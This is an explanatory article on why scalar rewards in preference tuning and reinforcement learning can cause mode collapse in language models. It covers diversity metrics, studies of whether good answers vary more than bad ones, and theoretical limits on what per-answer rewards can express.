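# Scalar Rewards and Output Diversity: Training Models When There Are Many Good Answers

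## Rewards, preference tuning and output diversity

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt. Developers first train it to predict a large amount of existing text, then tune it to give more useful answers. Much of this tuning assigns each answer a single number, the scalar reward, and adjusts the model to make the average reward high. Output diversity is the variety among the answers a model produces. Many prompts have a wide range of good answers, but a reward assigned to one answer at a time contains no information about the others.

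Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor for time. Before tuning, a model gives each of twenty distinct good answers with probability 2% and one stock bad answer with probability 60%. Good answers earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. Tuning could produce a model that gives a single good metaphor every time, or one that gives all twenty with probability 5% each. Both would average 1, the maximum, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove the general case for rewards of 1 and 0 in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The average reward equals the total probability of the correct answers, however the model divides it among them.

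The single-answer model is an extreme case of mode collapse. A mode is a group of answers that count as the same in substance, here one metaphor in all its possible wordings. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on few modes although other good ones exist. (The example has many good answers and one bad one by construction. Real tasks need not look like that.)

### How tuning changes the probabilities

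A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 50%, 40% and 10% make an answer with probability 2%. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, represents the possible texts as a tree, in which each answer is a path from root to leaf. A setting called temperature adjusts the token probabilities before each draw. Lowering it shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. At a very low temperature, the untuned model above would give its stock bad answer nearly every time.

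Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of tuning. Developers collect example answers and train the model to make them more probable, by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to their tokens. This objective does distinguish between the two tuned models. If the examples contain all twenty metaphors equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives each one a probability of 5%. The single-answer model has an infinite loss because it gives the other nineteen a probability of zero. The objective therefore favours a model that produces each answer as often as it appears in the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that training on few examples can leave a model too repetitive or too varied.

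Preference tuning replaces examples with comparisons. People, or another AI model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, developers then train a reward model: a language model with an added output layer that yields one number per answer. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Each answer has a score r, and

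P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If the judges like all twenty metaphors equally, the best-fitting scores are also equal, so the opening example's problem occurs again, with a learned reward in place of the 1s and 0s.

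Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. In the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and another network predicts the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative, and it stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction in that direction. The whole procedure, from human comparisons to PPO, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

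Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For each answer in a pair, it divides the answer's probability under the model being tuned by its probability under the reference model, which is the model before this training. It then trains the model to increase the preferred answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's. The logarithm of each ratio, times a constant, serves as r in the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO still assigns one number to each answer.

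A program can often judge answers to mathematics and coding problems. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward, and it is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Lambert's example, the task is to add the primes below 20. The checker extracts the model's final number and compares it with 77, so any method that reaches 77 earns the same reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a common algorithm for such rewards. It drops PPO's estimating network. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ten answers from the untuned model would typically include four good ones and six copies of the bad one. Each good answer then has an advantage of about +1.2, whichever of the twenty metaphors it contains, and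 each bad one has about −0.8. Once every answer in a group is good, all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the model. Both tuned models in the example have reached that point, so the reward does not move the single-answer model towards the other nineteen metaphors.

The reward is often only part of the objective, however. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, scaled by a coefficient β. The penalty is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. The even model has raised each good answer from 2% to 5%, a factor of 2.5, so its penalty is 0.92. The single-answer model has raised one answer from 2% to 100%, a factor of 50, so its penalty is 3.91. With a reward of 1 and β at 0.1, the even model scores 0.91 and the single-answer model scores 0.61.

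That result depends on the reference model spreading its probability evenly over the twenty. In general, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so an uneven reference model yields an uneven optimum. Developers also often leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that many teams removed it when training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because checkable rewards are harder to exploit and the teams wanted the model to explore further. At β = 0, the two tuned models again score equally on the objective, and which one results depends on the course of training.

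Released models are rarely trained with only one of these methods. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe that starts with general supervised fine-tuning, then trains separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, and finally trains one model on its own answers with the specialists as teachers. This mix of methods makes it hard to attribute a released model's repetitiveness to any one stage.

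### Measuring variety

Counting different answers requires a rule for when two answers differ. For some tasks, a program can apply that rule. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) presents *ModeBench*, a set of problems with many correct solutions, whose checking program returns both whether an answer is correct and which mode it belongs to. In a graph-colouring problem, each valid colouring is a mode, while in an algebra problem, a mode is a method of reaching the solution. Stories have no such checker. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) has an AI judge label each story under eight headings, including genre, location and the main character's name, then measures how varied the labels are under each heading and averages the results. How well this average captures the variety of the stories depends on the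 choice of headings.

Distinct n-grams, an older measure that needs less computation, avoids the problem by comparing only wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. It can be badly misleading, because answers that share a metaphor can score higher than answers with different ones. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, for a score of 0.67. "Time flows like a river" and "Hours run past as streams do" use the same metaphor but share no two-word run, so they score 1, the maximum.

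Mean embedding distance, a popular measure with known weaknesses, is meant to capture how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and the measure averages the distance over all pairs of answers. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 measures could correctly rank collections of texts that differed in one respect at a time: how many topics they covered, how evenly the texts were spread across the topics, or how far apart the topics were. Several measures did better than mean distance in all three respects, and Su and colleagues advise against using mean distance. The ranking of the measures shifted somewhat with the embedding model, and it may not carry over exactly to a few dozen answers to one prompt, since each collection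 held 10,000 sentences.

Where answers have mode labels, the effective number of modes is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally common modes that would give the same measured diversity. The usual version takes the share p of each mode, computes the entropy −Σ p ln p, and raises e to that power. Twenty equally common modes give 20, and a single mode gives 1. For a 90/10 split between two modes, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and e^0.325 is about 1.38, which is closer to one mode than two. Skobelev and colleagues use a different formula, 1/Σp², which gives 1.22 for the same split, so effective numbers from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

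The Vendi score extends the entropy version to answers without labels. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) takes the idea from ecology, where the same calculation gives an effective number of species. Friedman and Dieng start from a table of similarities between every pair of answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. They divide the table by the number of answers and apply the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which sum to one as shares do. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and count as about 1.75 answers. Friedman and Dieng also identify a defect of average distances that the score avoids. If modes are wholly unlike each other and equally common, going from twenty to forty raises the average distance only from 0.95 to 0.975 but doubles the Vendi score.

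Studies of reasoning mostly report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single prompt with success rate P, it equals 1 − (1 − P)^k. Pass@k measures coverage, and variety affects it only indirectly, through the average over many prompts. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves the first and never the second also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is still 50%.

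The table applies several of these measures to the running example, with one extra model that gives only five of the twenty good answers.

| Model | Average reward | pass@10 | Different good answers expected in 10 attempts | Effective number of modes among good answers | Chance that two good answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned: twenty good at 2%, one bad at 60% | 0.40 | 99.4% | 3.7 | 20 | 0.95 |
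| One good answer at 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Five good answers at 20% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Twenty good answers at 5% | 1.00 | 100% | 8.0 | 20 | 0.95 |

The five-answer model has lost fifteen modes, yet ten attempts yield more different good answers than before tuning because it no longer produces the bad one. d'Aliberti and colleagues object to raw counts because higher accuracy raises both pass@k and the number of distinct correct answers, which can hide a loss of variety. They prefer the measure in the last column, the probability that two correct answers belong to different modes. It levels off near 1, as average distance does, and is undefined for a model that never answers correctly.

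### Where variety matters

All these figures describe repeated answers to one prompt. A model can do well on them and still be monotonous across prompts. For instance, it might write twenty different poems about the sea, then reuse their imagery in its poems about cities. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) separates variety within one model from variety across models. If two companies' models each give one metaphor for time, a user who consults both may see two different metaphors or the same one twice.

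The practitioners interviewed in *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted consistency on facts and variety in creative writing. A loss of variety in creative work is obvious to someone who wants ten ideas to choose from, but hard to notice for someone who asks only once. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated note on the essayist Gwern's website, gives this as one reason the problem persists, since tuning improves the single answer that a casual user sees.

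Variety is also useful in repeated sampling. A developer may draw a hundred answers to a hard problem and keep one that passes a test, and a hundred copies of the same failed attempt are no more useful than one. Variety also protects against unexpected changes. Suppose a change rules out five of the twenty good answers, and nobody knows in advance which five. The even model still succeeds 75% of the time, while the single-answer model may drop to zero. Lochab and colleagues prove that an even spread over the correct answers gives the best guaranteed result in such cases.

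Training itself needs variety, because reinforcement learning of this kind can only reward answers that the model produces. When the model samples answers in groups of sixteen, an answer with probability 2% appears in about 28% of groups, and one with probability 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. Lochab and colleagues show that an answer expected to appear far less than once per group gets practically no reward signal and is unlikely to recover. As such answers become rarer, the model explores less, which leaves later training with fewer different answers to learn from.

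The remaining reason is that people hold different views, and researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. If 30% of a population opposes a policy and the model returns the majority opinion every time, the simulated survey shows no opposition. Rios-Sialer argues that the harm falls most heavily on minorities, whose stories are already scarce in the training data and disappear first when a model keeps only its most common outputs.

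## Whether good answers really vary more than bad ones

A model that repeated itself in the metaphor example lost good answers, because there were twenty good answers and only one bad one. If a task has one good answer and twenty bad ones, a repetitive model may have lost only bad answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that tuning can seem to reduce variety when all answers are counted, but increase it when only good enough answers are counted.

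To test whether good answers vary more than bad ones, researchers need one prompt and one source of answers, such as a model at a fixed temperature or a group of writers. They can then sort the answers into acceptable and unacceptable, apply the same rule for what counts as a mode to both groups, and compare the effective number of modes in each group and the distances between those modes. The bad answers should be mistakes that the model or writers actually make, because almost every possible string of words is a bad answer to almost every prompt.

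### Stories

The idea that good answers vary more than bad ones seems most natural in creative writing. Weak writing relies on clichés, which *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) defines as phrases that have lost their impact through overuse. Models also share stock material. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four current models contained at least one of eleven words, including character names, places and professions.

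That count covers all the stories, however, not only the weak ones. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may be good on its own. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) finds that human stories resemble one another less than model stories do, but that evaluators often find the best models' prose more pleasing. If those evaluators are right, the stories in the more uniform collection can be individually better.

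Weak stories also fail in different ways. For *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of creative writing, researchers read fifty pairs of stories, each with one story that readers had preferred. The preferred stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. Many of the losing stories were dry, which may be a shared failing, but others had confusing plots or strange diction, and one had too many characters. The researchers read the stories informally and did not count modes.

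Results on word analogies, however, hint that bad answers vary more than good ones. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people gave many different unusual completions, while models concentrated on a few. The models' completions earned higher ratings on average, but this advantage largely disappeared when only the most common answers from each group were compared, so the weaker human answers were apparently among the unusual ones.

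### Arithmetic

A sum has only one right value, so its correct answers cannot vary more than its wrong ones. How widely the wrong answers vary remains an open question, and it matters for majority voting, a common technique also called self-consistency. A model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent final answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains why this can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% splits evenly among ten wrong answers, each gets 7% and the right answer wins. But if one wrong answer gets 40%, that answer wins. The textbook gives an old example in which voting with 40 attempts per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

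Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, directly measured how much wrong answers vary. Two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off, answered each problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. Correct answers to these problems always agree, so a figure below 1 means that wrong answers vary more.

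| Problem set | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (hard competition problems) | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |

Ten equally common wrong answers would give a figure of 0.10, and two would give 0.50. Errors therefore vary widely on AIME and much less on multiple-choice questions. Reasoning made wrong answers agree more often in every comparison. It also left fewer errors to compare, so Althoubi repeated the test on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both settings, and the result held.

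A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all fifteen samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as model size increased, while varied errors fell sharply. The repeated errors were mostly specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Voting among one model's answers can't remove such errors, and it can do harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems for one family of small models and 65.7% for another.

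These figures all compare final values, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, examined the reasoning behind them. The answer to one AIME problem is the sum of two radii, 9 and 41. Of Qwen3-8B's 32 attempts, nine ended at 9, six at 0 and four at 41, and each wrong value came from a different misreading of the same intermediate result. By the 1/Σp² formula, those nineteen errors amount to 2.7 modes. An AI judge found that on 94% of problems, attempts with the same wrong value were more likely to share a basic error than attempts with different wrong values.

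The variety of wrong values is thus a fair guide to the variety of wrong ideas, but several good ideas can lead to the same right value. If we count methods, as *ModeBench* does for algebra, correct answers might well vary more than incorrect ones, but counts of final values cannot show whether they do.

### Refusals and the Self-Contrast assumption

*Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that good answers vary less than bad ones in most of what models do, as they do in arithmetic. The paper begins with Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, and gives three prompts as examples. One asks for some English cuss words, and the paper says raters always prefer a refusal, while a bad answer could contain any of them. Another asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. The good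 answers all reach 11, and the bad ones can go wrong anywhere. The last comes from someone with insomnia. Good answers to it are relevant, organised and detailed, while bad ones are short, disorganised or off the subject.

After arithmetic, refusals are the clearest case where good answers are alike, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* likewise lists safety among the areas where uniform answers are desirable. The cuss-word prompt is an odd example, though, because the answer is in any dictionary. If a mild list is acceptable, good answers include both refusals and lists. Many sensitive prompts are mixed in this way. In an example from the same paper, a good answer about severe chronic pain should always avoid dangerous doses but can offer a range of treatments. The insomnia prompt is even weaker evidence that good answers are alike, because two organised, detailed answers share a format but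 may give different advice, such as keeping a fixed waking time or seeing a doctor.

The Self-Contrast method builds on the assumption that good answers vary less than bad ones. A model writes 32 answers to a prompt that already has one good example answer. An embedding model discards the answers most similar to the example, and DPO then treats the example as preferred and some of the remaining answers as rejected. In the mathematical argument, σ₁ is the standard deviation of the training signal among good answers, and σ₂ is the standard deviation among bad ones. Liu, Song and colleagues assume that σ₁ is much smaller than σ₂. If the two signals are uncorrelated, one good answer with unlimited bad ones gives as accurate an estimate as 1 + σ₂²/σ₁² ordinary pairs. If σ₂ is three times σ₁, that is ten pairs.

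Adding bad answers improved scores on the conversation test MT-Bench. On a set of 18,000 prompts, ordinary DPO scored 7.22, while Self-Contrast scored 7.28, 7.39 and 7.41 with one, eight and sixteen rejected answers per prompt. But the formula predicts some benefit, equivalent to at most two pairs, even if good and bad answers vary equally, so these gains are poor evidence for the assumption. The filter is also risky where the assumption fails. A reward model confirmed that answers far from the example were usually worse, but a good answer from another mode is also far from the example, and the method would train the model to avoid it.

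### Moral dilemmas

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) concluded that they had been wrong to expect good answers to moral dilemmas to vary. They had expected this because people who reason well can still disagree about such dilemmas. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on MoReBench, which has one set of real-world dilemmas and another that calls for reasoning within a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. Each question comes with weighted criteria written by people. An answer's reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria it met, minus the weighted share of faults it contained. A small model trained on GPT-5's judgements marked the answers. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the real-world set, but only 69% on the ethical theory set.

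PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO maximise reward. The fifth algorithm, FlowRL, trains the model towards a distribution in which answers with equal rewards have equal probabilities. The scores below are for single answers.

| Training | Real-world: Qwen | Real-world: Llama | Theories: Qwen | Theories: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
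| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues infer that alignment tasks do not inherently need algorithms that preserve diversity, which is a broader claim than the table supports. DAPO scored highest in every comparison, but FlowRL, which preserves diversity, always beat PPO and GRPO, so reward maximisers as a group did not do better. The test also measures the average reward of single answers, so variety does not raise a model's score.

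Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that good moral answers are more alike than good mathematical ones. They converted 500 high-reward answers per question to embeddings and plotted them with t-SNE, a method for drawing such data in two dimensions. In the six cases shown, the mathematical answers formed several clusters and the moral ones gathered around a single region. They judged this by eye and report no measure of concentration. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts the distances between groups.

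They also compared six answers, two from each of three training methods, about a fashion blogger under pressure from a brand to praise a bad dress. All six recommended writing an honest, constructive review and speaking to the brand privately. The answers may agree because this is the right advice, or equally because the criteria reward it. Zhang and colleagues accept that their findings depend on how the reward is built. Either way, the plots contain no low-reward answers, so they cannot show whether good moral answers vary more than bad ones.

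### Is what to avoid finite?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues for something close to the original premise. In Cheng's view, no finite set of comparisons can capture what people prefer, because preferences depend on who is asking and why, and because qualities such as detail, tone and length affect one another. Cheng describes what people reject as a finite list of separate prohibitions, such as "do not fabricate citations", which a checker can apply one by one. Each new prohibition only removes possible answers, and Cheng claims that after enough of them, whatever remains is approximately acceptable.

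But a short list of rules can forbid an endless variety of answers. "Do not get the sum wrong" is one rule with infinitely many ways to break it, and applying it requires working out the sum. One of Cheng's own examples, that Paris is not the capital of Germany, rules out only one city among thousands, while naming Berlin answers the question. Ruling out bad answers also does not guarantee that the remaining ones are good, since an empty answer violates none of Cheng's sample prohibitions. The argument works best for safety, where a few rules can cover many harmful texts. Cheng concedes that it may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone.

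Cheng and the Self-Contrast paper make nearly opposite assumptions about which answers are alike, yet both recommend learning heavily from bad answers, so we can't tell from the success of such training which assumption is right.

### Training on wrong answers only

Cheng's main experimental support comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trained models only on their mistakes. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When a model is trained on a wrong answer, the logit of each token in that answer falls in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The logit of each alternative token rises in proportion to pq, where q is the alternative's probability.

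Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the model draws the first one in an answer that turns out to be wrong. The logits change by −0.25, +0.15, +0.075 and +0.025, times the step size. With a step of 1, the new probabilities are about 41%, 37%, 17% and 5%. The second token gains most, whether or not it leads to a correct answer. If the drawn answer is correct, the signs reverse and the second token loses most, even if it leads to another correct answer.

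Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. They trained one version only on correct attempts, another only on wrong ones, and a weighted version on both, with the reward for correct attempts multiplied by 0.1. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
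| Correct attempts only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Weighted | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Learning only from mistakes produced most of the improvement on a single attempt and kept or raised the original model's coverage. Learning only from successes reduced coverage on all three tests. The AIME differences are small in absolute terms, because the test has only 30 problems and the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two of them.

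Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of training steps with this method, though not with its weighted version. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on wrong answers alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this only matched DAPO's pass@32. It damaged the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and led Qwen3-8B-Base to produce garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens, which eventually makes irrelevant ones more common. This directly challenges Cheng's convergence claim, because the penalties had removed many errors and what remained was still not acceptable.

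None of these studies counted modes among both good and bad answers and found more among the good ones. Stories come closest to fitting the premise that good answers vary more.

| Task | Good answers | Bad answers | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Often surprising | Shared clichés, but also individual failures | Fits in part; not measured directly |
| Word analogies, by people | Common completions rate well | Apparently in the varied tail | Probably reversed |
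| Mathematics, by final value | One value | Several values, widely scattered on AIME | Reversed |
| Multiple choice | One option | Often the same wrong option | Reversed, but narrowly |
| Mathematics, by method | Sometimes several methods | No comparable count | Unmeasured |
| Harmful requests | Mostly refusals | Any harmful content | Reversed in argument; unmeasured |
| Personal advice | Similar format, possibly different advice | Short, disorganised or irrelevant | Unmeasured |
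| Moral dilemmas | One main cluster in a few plots | Absent from the plots | Unmeasured |

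## Theory: what a single score per answer can express

Some tasks have many good answers, and whether a scalar reward can represent them depends on why there are many. Several answers may be equally good, in which case they can have equal scores. Readers may want different things, and then a single score per answer averages over their preferences without information about which reader the answer is for. Or an answer's value may depend on what else the model has produced, which no score given to one answer at a time can express. For example, a tenth metaphor comparing time to a river is of little use after nine others like it.

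### Equally good answers and different readers

Equal scores can mark answers as equally good, but they cannot make a model use all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove this as part of a general result about policies. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, so a language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to each prompt. A reward can specify which actions are permitted in each situation, but every policy that uses only permitted actions is then optimal, even if it never uses some of them.

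Differences between readers cause another problem. Suppose half the readers of an explanation are children and half are physicists. Explanation A scores 1 with children and 0 with physicists, B does the reverse, and a compromise C scores 0.6 with everyone. Averaged over readers, A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.6, so a model that maximises the average gives everyone C. Giving A to the children and B to the physicists would score 1. The model misses this because the prompt doesn't identify the reader, not because the score is a single number. If the prompt did identify the reader, A could score 1 for a child and 0 for a physicist.

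### Why no score can favour a mixture

The case where an answer's worth depends on the other answers is different, because a short proof rules out every possible per-answer score. Let r(y) be the score of answer y and p(y) the probability that a model gives it. The expected reward is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y).

Now take a second model with probabilities q(y), and build a mixture that uses the first model with chance λ and the second otherwise. The mixture gives answer y with probability λp(y) + (1 − λ)q(y), so its expected reward is

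J(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λJ(p) + (1 − λ)J(q).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, so a mixture can tie with its parts but can never be better than both. The proof doesn't depend on the values of r, so a better reward model would not help.

Yet a mixture is often better. Suppose a user draws two answers to the same prompt, and the pair's value is the number of distinct good answers in it. A model that always gives A averages 1. An even mix of A and B gives one of each half the time, so it averages 1.5. If A has probability p and B has the rest, the average is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is 1.375 when p is 25%. A per-answer score that rates A and B equally has the same average for every mix of the two. With more good answers, the average value of a pair is 2 − Σp², which uses the same sum as the 1/Σp² formula for the effective number of modes. For twenty equally likely metaphors,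 it is 1.95.

The proof covers the reward but not the KL penalty, which depends on the model's own probabilities and so makes the full objective curved. With the penalty included, a mixture can score higher than any of its components, as the even model did in the opening example.

Decision theorists call this restriction the independence axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. If A and B are equally good, and B takes the place of the chocolate, the axiom makes a flip between A and B exactly as good as a flip between B and B, which is just B. Anyone who strictly prefers the mixture to B therefore violates the axiom.

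The reward hypothesis in the paper's title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's conjecture that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward can capture all goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues prove that it holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy independence and four other axioms. Two of these require preferences to cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. A third requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good. The fourth limits how an early step may change the value of later ones.

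### Rewards given step by step

Much of the theory concerns agents that take many actions and receive a reward after each. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, and show that for some sets, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best. One such set contains the policies that always move a robot on a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

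Spelling is a similar case in text. Suppose a two-sentence story may use British or American spelling but must be consistent, and its reward is the sum of scores given to each sentence separately. The two consistent versions together contain the same four sentences as the two inconsistent versions, so both pairs have the same total reward. If both consistent versions get the highest possible reward, both inconsistent versions must get it too.

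In the paper's smallest example, an agent passes through two states and must take a different action in each. This is like asking a model for a metaphor twice and requiring two different answers. The acceptable pairs are AB and BA, and their scores add up to the same total as the scores of AA and BB, even if the developer scores the two requests by different rules. Per-answer scores therefore cannot place both varied pairs above both repeated pairs. This holds even for a model that plans its two answers, so the problem does not depend on randomness.

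Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can score differently as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. Some tasks meet this standard. For example, if the user wants at least one A, scoring A as 1 and B as 0 gives AA 2, AB and BA 1 each, and BB 0, so every acceptable pair scores higher than the unacceptable one. Asking for two different answers still fails, because AA or BB always scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of AB and BA.

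Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. This suggests varied behaviour is especially hard to specify, though Abel and colleagues warn that the trend may be specific to the environments they chose.

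For language models, the most important condition is that a Markov reward does not depend on the past. A reward model scores a whole answer at once, so it can easily reward consistent spelling within that answer. Bowling and colleagues note more generally that such counterexamples violate their axiom about steps over time, and that a fuller description of the state can remove them. But if the goal is for two answers to use different metaphors, the state used to score one answer has to include the other.

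Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard than Abel and colleagues. A reward must rank all policies correctly, not only pick out the best ones, because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the best policy. They examine three kinds of task under this standard.

| Kind of task | Example | What a Markov reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective | Maximise the lowest of several average rewards | Only objectives equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of the rewards |
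| Risk-sensitive | Prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0 | No change to how totals are valued beyond rescaling and shifting them |
| Modal | Always be able to return to the start | The task in one known environment, but not in all environments with the same reward |

The risk result assumes that rewards one step later count for at least half as much, and that every sequence of steps matters, including sequences that are impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that it can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where no path leads back to an earlier state. Text generation has this shape, so a developer can transform the score of a finished answer in any way. The modal result has little force here either, because the environment is known: each new token is added to the text. (Both results remain relevant to language-model agents that act on outside systems.)

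The multi-objective result does apply to ordinary answers. Suppose a developer wants to maximise the average value for whichever group of readers fares worse. If only A and B are available, always giving A leaves the physicists with 0, and always giving B leaves the children with 0. An even mix gives each group 0.5. The mix is better than either answer alone, so no per-answer score can represent this objective.

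### The dispute over "reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise from maximising a reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and planning to decide where to hide them. Silver and colleagues add that a scalar reward can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk.

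In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that intelligent behaviour involves conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum cannot select some good compromises between them. Suppose one poem scores 10 for clarity and 0 for originality, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. With weights that add up to 1, the third poem always gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5, so the weighted sum never selects the third. But an editor who judges a poem by its weaker quality would choose it. Vamplew and colleagues also cite lexicographic preferences, under which the slightest gain in one objective outweighs any gain in another.

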